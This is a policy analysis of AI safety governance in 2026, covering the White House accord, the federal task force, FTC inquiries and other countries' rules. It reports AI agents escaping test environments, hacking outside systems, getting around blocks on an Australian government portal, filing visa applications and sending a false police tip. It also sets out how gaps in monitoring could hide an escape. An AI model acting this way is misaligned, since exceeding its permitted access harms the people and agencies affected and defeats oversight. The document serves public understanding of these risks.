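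Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful in advance, but they work less well for very large harms because a company can pay only what it has. If AI agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, many developers could not cover it. Lawsuits would be no remedy in the case that reporters asked Trump about in Dallas, because nobody would be left to sue.

That leaves the judgement of a strong and smart president, which has some advantages over rules because a president can respond to something that no legislator foresaw. But he can respond only to dangers he knows about, and without Biden's reporting requirement he depends largely on what developers volunteer. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, while Coxon's warning covered the rest of the decade.

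### "Things that won't happen"

Trump did not say which of the feared events would not happen, or how he knew. Small versions of some of them had already happened, including the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself had disclosed.

The warnings of catastrophe are still forecasts, and Trump was entitled to doubt them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who supported Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Amodei's forecast about the internet is easier to check because it covers a set period, from March to September 2027.

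But someone can agree with Trump that a disaster probably won't happen and still want safeguards. A person who puts the risk at 10% expects people to survive, but few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Doing nothing is justified only if the risk is tiny, or if safeguards would be useless or more dangerous than the risk itself. Trump's argument about China is an attempt to show that safeguards would be more dangerous, so he relies on it more than his flat predictions suggest.

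Trump's remark that AI would be "more good than bad" does not settle the matter either, because Amodei is at least as hopeful and thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. The two men disagree about whether slowing down somewhat would endanger those benefits or protect them.

### Can companies slow down without the government?

Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote on 13 September that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories, and that he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it. But he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic.

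This was a fair challenge, because companies can do a good deal by themselves, without an act of Congress. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. Altman also said he would put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators.

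A company that slows down alone can lose customers and investors to its rivals, and the public still gets the dangerous models a few months later from somebody less careful. Berkowitz similarly argues that the money at stake makes it hard to imagine companies holding back when they are unsure that competitors will. Amodei adds that a company has more influence over others' safety practices when it is in the lead. Slowing down alone may therefore reduce a company's ability to make the industry safer.

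Sacks wrote that if the companies wanted to avoid superintelligence, the simplest course was an agreement among themselves, the Associated Press reported. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei had said the day before that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The companies might well need permission after all for the agreement Sacks recommended. Altman wanted help with coordination between countries, another part of the problem that no company can solve.

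Amodei still wanted a law in November, after two months of voluntary steps. He proposed that it require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits" to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement. Vance's worry about Trojan horses applies here, since Anthropic would be helping to design rules for its competitors. But a law would bind those competitors too, so a careful company could slow down without having to trust them to do the same.

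## What does the 2026 White House accord commit companies to?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their own models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to hire outsiders to check that the monitoring works. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is only one page long, so the companies decide most of the details.

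### Why Trump signed

Two weeks earlier Trump had written that a strong president was the only control AI needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson was already asking for AI executives and politicians to meet. On 13 September he told CNN that they should "sit down and figure out what the right balance is", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He ruled out a moratorium. By 28 September he was also asking for "transparency" and "some oversight", as CNA's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance* reported.

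In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, about 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Standard's *Trump to host Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Amodei, and other AI titans Tuesday* (2026)). An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

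The midterm elections were five weeks away, and candidates in both parties faced anger over data centres. In the days before the meeting, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached the websites of three federal agencies, and then held back its newest model over safety concerns (The Straits Times' *AI bosses to attend meeting with Trump as safety pressure builds*).

Reporters documented all of this, but the idea that the polls or the election changed Trump's mind is an inference, and his own remarks that day don't support it. A few hours before the signing, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). But a voluntary accord let him respond to worried voters without regulating anyone, which may be why it appealed to him. Amodei may also have influenced him at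 a private dinner on 27 September, but the White House did not disclose what they discussed (Qazinform, *Trump, Johnson expected to meet AI industry leaders amid oversight debate*, 2026).

### The four layers

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. xAI had never joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had joined them but did not sign the accord, though Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

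The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
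2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

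The first layer goes beyond the June 2026 order because it covers alignment and applies long before release, when incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face can happen. The promise about hacking closely matches that year's incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

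Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already took some of the other steps or had promised to. The 2023 commitments called for outside experts to attack models and look for flaws. Under the accord's third layer, outsiders also examine the company's controls. This matters because a model can pass every test even if the software meant to monitor it is switched off.

### What the accord leaves open

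Each company can choose its own auditor. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and does not define "independent", so a firm that also does consulting for the developer might qualify. It creates no common or government-appointed auditor and specifies no single way of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). State law may eventually fill part of this gap, since California has just created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

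The companies also do not promise to publish the auditors' findings. This is a step back from 2023, when they promised public reports on their models' safety tests. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the accord's four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. An audit that only directors read seems unlikely to do that.

The accord is also vague about what happens after a failure. Companies have to fix problems but have no deadline for doing so. They don't have to pause training, delay a release or tell the government, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring a problem.

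### Where an audit finding could stop

Suppose a company runs AI agents in two test environments. Its monitoring software records every attempt to reach the internet from the first but, because of a configuration mistake, records nothing from the second.

The first layer gives no warning because the faulty control is the one that would have raised the alarm. The internal team could catch the mistake by planting a harmless agent in each environment, telling it to try to get out, and checking whether the alert goes off. Suppose the team does this and finds the gap. Fixing it would close the second environment for three weeks and delay a launch, so a manager rates the problem as minor and schedules the repair for the summer.

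The external auditor arrives in February. It finds the gap only if its contract, which the company wrote, covers the second environment. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year also has a reason to word its report mildly. This one reports bluntly that for four months the company could not have detected an escape.

The accord sets no deadline for repairs. When the report reaches the board committee, the directors could close the environment that afternoon. They could also accept the manager's argument that the repair can wait until after the launch, and still say they were making sure the company fixed the problem.

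The accord does not require the company to report the finding to officials, customers or the owners of any computers the agents might have reached. State laws on incident reporting could apply if an agent had escaped, but without records the company may never know whether one did.

The audit would still have been useful, because the directors now have a written warning. If an agent causes damage, they will find it hard to argue in court that nobody warned them.

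### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

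The White House did not publish the charter at first. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* describes a copy that Politico obtained. The charter calls for measures to prepare government and industry for AI threats, and for a report on AI's risks. The report must cover civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of overregulation. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers to the group.

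The task force has 120 days, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend its work or hand it to another agency. The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so the deadline is 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

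By then the task force had dealt with its first incident. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had filed 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and one more in May. Officials processed none of them. The company also reported that a model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July.

The task force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a voluntary step (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). It warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Clayton demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone affected. But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* pointed out that the task force named no penalty for late reporting.

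This probably did not create a legal duty. A task force cannot make law by issuing a statement, and the charter includes the question of whether AI companies *should* be legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. That question would make little sense if federal law already required it. Companies may heed the warning anyway, since the officials who gave it include the head of an agency that can sue them and a Pentagon official who still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael is now building the system through which companies will report incidents.

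Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said that the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

### The December milestones

The accord had no dates in it. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026):

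| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor alignment and unexpected access to computer systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

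These deadlines make the accord much easier to check, since a company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not. They are also modest. No auditor has to finish an audit by either date, so the board committees may well hold their first meetings before they have one to read. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, contains nothing about publication.

### Who could enforce a voluntary promise?

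Nobody has the job of enforcing the accord. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He announced the task force a few days later but gave it no enforcement role, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, have since taken charge of a working group on the accord. They can ask companies about their progress and embarrass any that fall behind.

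Consumer protection law offers a less direct route, through the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Although no law made these companies promise to hire an auditor, the commission could bring a case if one of them tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and none does.

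A first case of this kind usually ends with an order to stop, and the company pays a fine only if it breaks that order. Facebook, now Meta, for example, settled FTC charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

The accord would be an awkward basis for such a case. The commission would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the companies chose. It would also have to show that customers cared about these commitments, and few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's board committees. The December milestones are more useful to a prosecutor, except the one companies only "aim to" meet.

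The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has made no promise. It covers conduct that causes substantial harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Failing to contain an AI agent is somewhat similar, but the victim may be a police department or a rival company rather than a consumer, and it is less clear that the law protects them.

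### The FTC's inquiry

The commission confirmed on 30 September, the day after the signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so the accord did not cause it.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The inquiry also covers METR, the non-profit that had studied some of the incidents for the companies. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The commission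 had announced no charges by 4 November.

The request for marketing material suggests that the commission is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened in their laboratories, as it would to build a deception case. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force the company to change how it designs its models.

Ferguson told Reuters in September that logs from the incidents showed the systems following instructions they had been given, not acting on their own. If he is right, the companies are easier to blame, because they gave the instructions. His account is hard to reconcile with the coordination that METR and Redwood Research found among the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be partly true, since an agent told to solve a hacking exercise may go on to attack a target nobody mentioned.

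Ferguson's two jobs could also conflict. As a vice chair of the task force, he helps oversee a voluntary scheme that the president has praised, and as head of the commission, he may have to sue some of the companies in it. But what he learns in one job could help him in the other.

State attorneys general can act without the president, under their states' consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors.

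Companies might be sued for holding the regular meetings on standards that the accord calls for. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise competition concerns similar to those in California, where private plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of illegally coordinating to slow AI development. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still reportedly plan to start a joint safety group by early 2027 (Business Today's *Trump to sit down with tech CEOs on AI* (2026)).

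### Should the companies police themselves?

When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." That is a reason to trust six executives, but the accord also depends on thousands of their employees and on whoever runs the companies next.

Johnson's better argument was that the technology had already made obsolete much of the work of a House task force, which spent most of a year on AI and published its proposals in December 2024 (Turton (2026), in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*). Companies can revise a standard at their next meeting, while Congress may need years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. *The Joint Commitment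 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety above their share price. Anthropic filed to go public four weeks later. Investors would certainly punish a company whose model caused a disaster, but until then they mostly reward speed. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, said the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Companies also have a discouraging record on earlier promises, scoring only 53% on average when researchers checked the 2023 commitments.

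Schatz was speaking for a bill that its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, had asked the Senate to pass that day by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

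Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and said a federal standard also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He is working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called that day for mandatory testing before release.

Johnson's point about speed is a good reason to let companies and their engineers write the technical tests, but it isn't a reason to keep the results private or to let companies ignore them without penalty. Congress could require the audit and leave its contents to people who can update them.

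On 12 October, Kupor suggested a similar system, in which independent auditors would report to company boards and officials would keep the ability to check the results and take enforcement action. He said the government would check for itself rather than rely on the companies' assurances, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under that system, someone who could order a repair might learn of the gap in the imaginary company's monitoring. To see the audits, officials would need the companies' permission or a law that gave them access.

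## How have other heads of government responded?

The European Union has a law on the most capable AI models, China makes companies register chatbots before the public can use them, and Britain has tested models for three years, but only with their developers' permission. Leaders' speeches are much more alike than their rules. China's Xi Jinping, India's Narendra Modi and Britain's Andy Burnham have all said that humans must keep control of AI.

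### Britain: three prime ministers and one institute

In an October 2023 article in The Irish Times (2023), Rishi Sunak wrote that some experts thought humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that "we should not be alarmist about this". He said he had taken the highly unusual step of publishing the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. That autumn he set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. At a summit he hosted in November, leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release.

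Rishi Sunak did not propose an AI law. His science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Parliament that a bill would take about a year and that the next models would arrive within six months, according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. The opposition's Matt Rodda pointed out that the government had included a bill on London's pedicabs in that week's legislative programme. Donelan's timeline was a good reason to start testing immediately, but it did not justify putting off a bill, which could have been in force by early 2025 if work had begun then.

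The institute also had no legal right to examine developers' models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not given it early access. Later that year, the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

Keir Starmer's Labour party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 his government agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI. It promised to consult on one shortly and to give the institute a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

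The same month, Starmer published a plan for AI that focused on growth and barely mentioned safety. In February his government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) cites anonymous Labour sources who told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired Parliament's technology committee, raised the same suspicion with the science minister. Neither the sources nor Onwurah proved it, but the bill did not appear. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) was still calling for the bill that December, and a speaker in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

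The UK institute's new name mattered less than the lack of an AI bill. The institute kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and AI was not among his main interests. A week into the job he posted a video captioned "Can AI build a train?" He appointed a separate AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet, but said he had needed persuading to do so, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

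In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That month Burnham told the United Nations that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and offered Britain as an "honest broker". His officials were meanwhile threatening to legislate if developers did not give Britain full visibility of new models (LBC, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

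### What Burnham announced on 30 November

Two directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Burnham read parts of their letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They worried most that companies now use AI to build their next models, and might eventually do so with no human involvement.

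"Humans must always retain control over AI systems," Burnham said in a statement published with the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails as a starting point:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
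- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks. Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the companies.
- AI serves the public, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A government could ask for the second and third guardrails now. The first is much harder because nobody knows how to guarantee it for the systems Burnham is worried about. The institute warned in its letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. None of the four guardrails covers what should happen to a model if its developer cannot show that it is under control.

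Burnham's measures at home mostly aimed to defend against attacks. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government's budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

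Burnham had an immediate reason to care about defence, because a cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the attackers had used AI tools. Britain's cyber security agency had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the bill mainly regulates the likely victims of attacks and the firms that run their computers. Burnham acknowledged it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

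### Should Britain have waited for other countries?

When MPs asked Burnham about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Parliament's human rights committee had called for such a bill in September. In its reply on 20 November, the government stressed the work of existing regulators, and it has set no timetable for a bill.

There is a reasonable case for this order. American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models, so a British law would apply to most of them only when they sell in Britain. The institute also tests models by permission, and a law that annoyed Washington or the developers could put that access at risk. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said the institute gives Britain "special access" to American models, and that this is partly why the government wants to stay in step with the United States (Nation.Cymru's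 *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). He did not think this should stop Britain from supporting mandatory tests.

Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The timing is a problem because the period in which Dario Amodei feared that a group of AI agents could take over the internet ends two months earlier, in September 2027. Burnham accepted that governments might have to act before the summit, but he did not commit to a British law in the meantime.

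The compact also needs the agreement of governments that may not want it. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to the Politico report that enikos.gr summarises. One senior figure in the report suggested something closer to a "coalition of the willing". It could go ahead without the United States or China, but would then leave out the countries where companies build the most capable models.

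Some of the compact doesn't need a treaty. Britain could require any company that sells a frontier model there to report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators, as the second and third guardrails suggest. The European Union already requires most of this by law, and the large American developers still sell there. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles. Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI for safety work. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories had asked for intervention (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If so, this is a good time to write these duties into law, while the companies would find it awkward to object.

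### China: strict rules, mostly about content

Xi gave his fullest statement on AI risk in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at an annual conference he had never attended before. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He had made similar points to the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025, speaking of "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities.

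He also encouraged open-source AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", by which he meant putting one country's security above that of others. Bluewin's *Xi Calls for Greater Control Over Artificial Intelligence* connects this remark to the temporary US restrictions of June 2026, although Xi named no country. His support for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with his call for control, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

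Xi's government has had binding rules for longer than any other discussed here. Under measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawful training data and exclude content that endangers national security or social stability. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

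A technical standard published in 2024 describes the assessment. Before release, the developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It must also have a set of at least 500 questions that the model should not answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Trump's June 2026 order does not require a pre-release test with a pass mark.

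But most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot tells people, including discrimination, commercial misconduct, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 measures also exempt research and internal use, so they would not have covered an escape from a test environment like the one at OpenAI in July. A national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, does cover loss of control, but it is only guidance. Xi's statements about human control therefore go well beyond what his government requires.

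Chinese companies built many of the world's best open-weight models while China's rules required approval before release, so a government can impose such a requirement without destroying its AI industry. It is less clear whether companies could cope as easily with a test of dangerous capabilities, because filtering out banned topics is easier than making a capable model safe.

### The European Union: a law its leaders keep trying to soften

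The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to a general law on frontier models. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. This power helps catch capable models that a compute threshold would miss, but only if officials notice them.

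A developer of such a model must do the following:

- tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold
- test the model, including by red-teaming it
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers must comply too.

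Under the EU's AI Act, a company assesses the risks of its own models and can release them without permission, though officials can overrule it afterwards. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act, so refusing has a much smaller effect than refusing a voluntary commitment in Washington.

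President Emmanuel Macron of France has been the most prominent critic of the EU's AI Act among European leaders. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the most general AI models with codes of conduct. Negotiators rejected most of that proposal and agreed on a text in December. Days later, Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and praised the French AI company Mistral, then a few months old. In February 2025, he promised simpler rules at a summit he hosted in Paris.

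Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause in the EU's AI Act in June 2025. At a meeting in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The next day, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

Macron's warning has some merit, because Europe has no developer at the frontier and small companies find it harder than Google does to pay for compliance. But the warning applies much better to the high-risk rules, which cover thousands of ordinary businesses, than to the duties on frontier models, which fall on a handful of developers able to spend tens of millions on a training run. The Commission's proposal reflected that difference by leaving the main frontier duties unchanged. European leaders have talked about loosening the AI Act as a whole while mostly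 criticizing the parts that matter least for catastrophic risks.

### India and Australia: no frontier developers, light rules

Modi proposed a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, a year before Burnham did. He wanted human oversight, "safety by design", transparency, and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. He said AI systems that affect people's lives or security should be "auditable". He also complained that technology was concentrating opportunities and resources in a few hands, and preferred open-source models to exclusive ones (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*).

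Modi has asked for less at home than in his proposed compact. On 1 March 2024 his technology ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. In November 2025, weeks before Modi's speech in Johannesburg, it issued guidelines that recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. India has since imposed binding rules on labelling and removing deepfakes, which match one part of the compact, but no Indian law requires frontier developers to undergo audits.

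On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent researching health spending had got around blocks on a government agency's portal of Medicare statistics, read non-public files and written new ones. The government found no sign that the agent had reached personal data, and the defence minister called the effect "relatively minor".

Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told Australia on 10 September, through a public mailbox, so the responsible minister didn't hear until five days after that (Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*). According to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*, he telephoned Sam Altman to express "extreme concern" and called the notification "unacceptable".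 His government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce.

The European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about a break-in at a statistics portal after it found out. A European leader could at least have argued that the code's deadline applied, although such a break-in might not count as serious.

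In 2024 Albanese's government in Australia consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it set them aside in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute. Grattan (2026) wrote in *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* that the break-in strengthened the case he was by then making for tough guardrails.

### Do leaders go easier on AI if their own companies build it?

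| Government | What it mainly relies on | Power to stop a frontier model | Frontier developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | State testing, by agreement with companies | No specific power | Google DeepMind, which an American company owns |
| China | Law, with registration before public release | Yes, for services offered to the public | Several, some months behind the leaders |
| European Union | Law, with a code of practice | Yes, after release | None at the very front; Mistral is the best known |
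| India | Existing laws and voluntary guidelines | No specific power | None |
| Australia | Existing laws and a new institute | No specific power | None |

Having AI developers at home seems to make leaders more protective of them. Macron objected to the rules on general-purpose models just as France gained a company that would have to follow them. In September 2026 Germany, Canada and Ireland supported a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, while the United States and China, which have most of the developers, did not. Britain did not support it either, although it depends on American companies more than it protects its own.

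The theory doesn't fit the other countries in the table. China has more frontier developers than any country except the United States, and it regulates them before they release their models. Its government already controlled what people could publish online and extended that control to chatbots, so politics explains its rules better than the state of its industry does. India and Australia have no frontier developer to protect, yet neither has imposed binding rules on foreign developers.

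Bargaining power explains those two cases better. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich by world standards, and a developer that left would lose a large part of its revenue. Australia has only about 28 million people, so if it imposed strict duties alone, a company might release its models there late or not at all. India has a large population but wants investment and access to the best models. Its ministry asked for more but retreated within two weeks.

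Britain is unusual because its institute can offer companies expertise they find useful in exchange for access. Through this arrangement, Britain has learned what new models can do, often before their public release. But the prime minister has no way to act on a bad result except to telephone the developer, as Albanese did.

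## What have leaders agreed with one another on AI safety?

Leaders have held four summits on AI since 2023, and each produced a declaration that is not legally binding. The United States and China, whose companies train nearly all frontier models, both signed the first and fourth declarations. Of the two, only the United States signed the second and only China signed the third. In November 2026, Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a day after telling Pacific leaders that he opposed international regulation of it.

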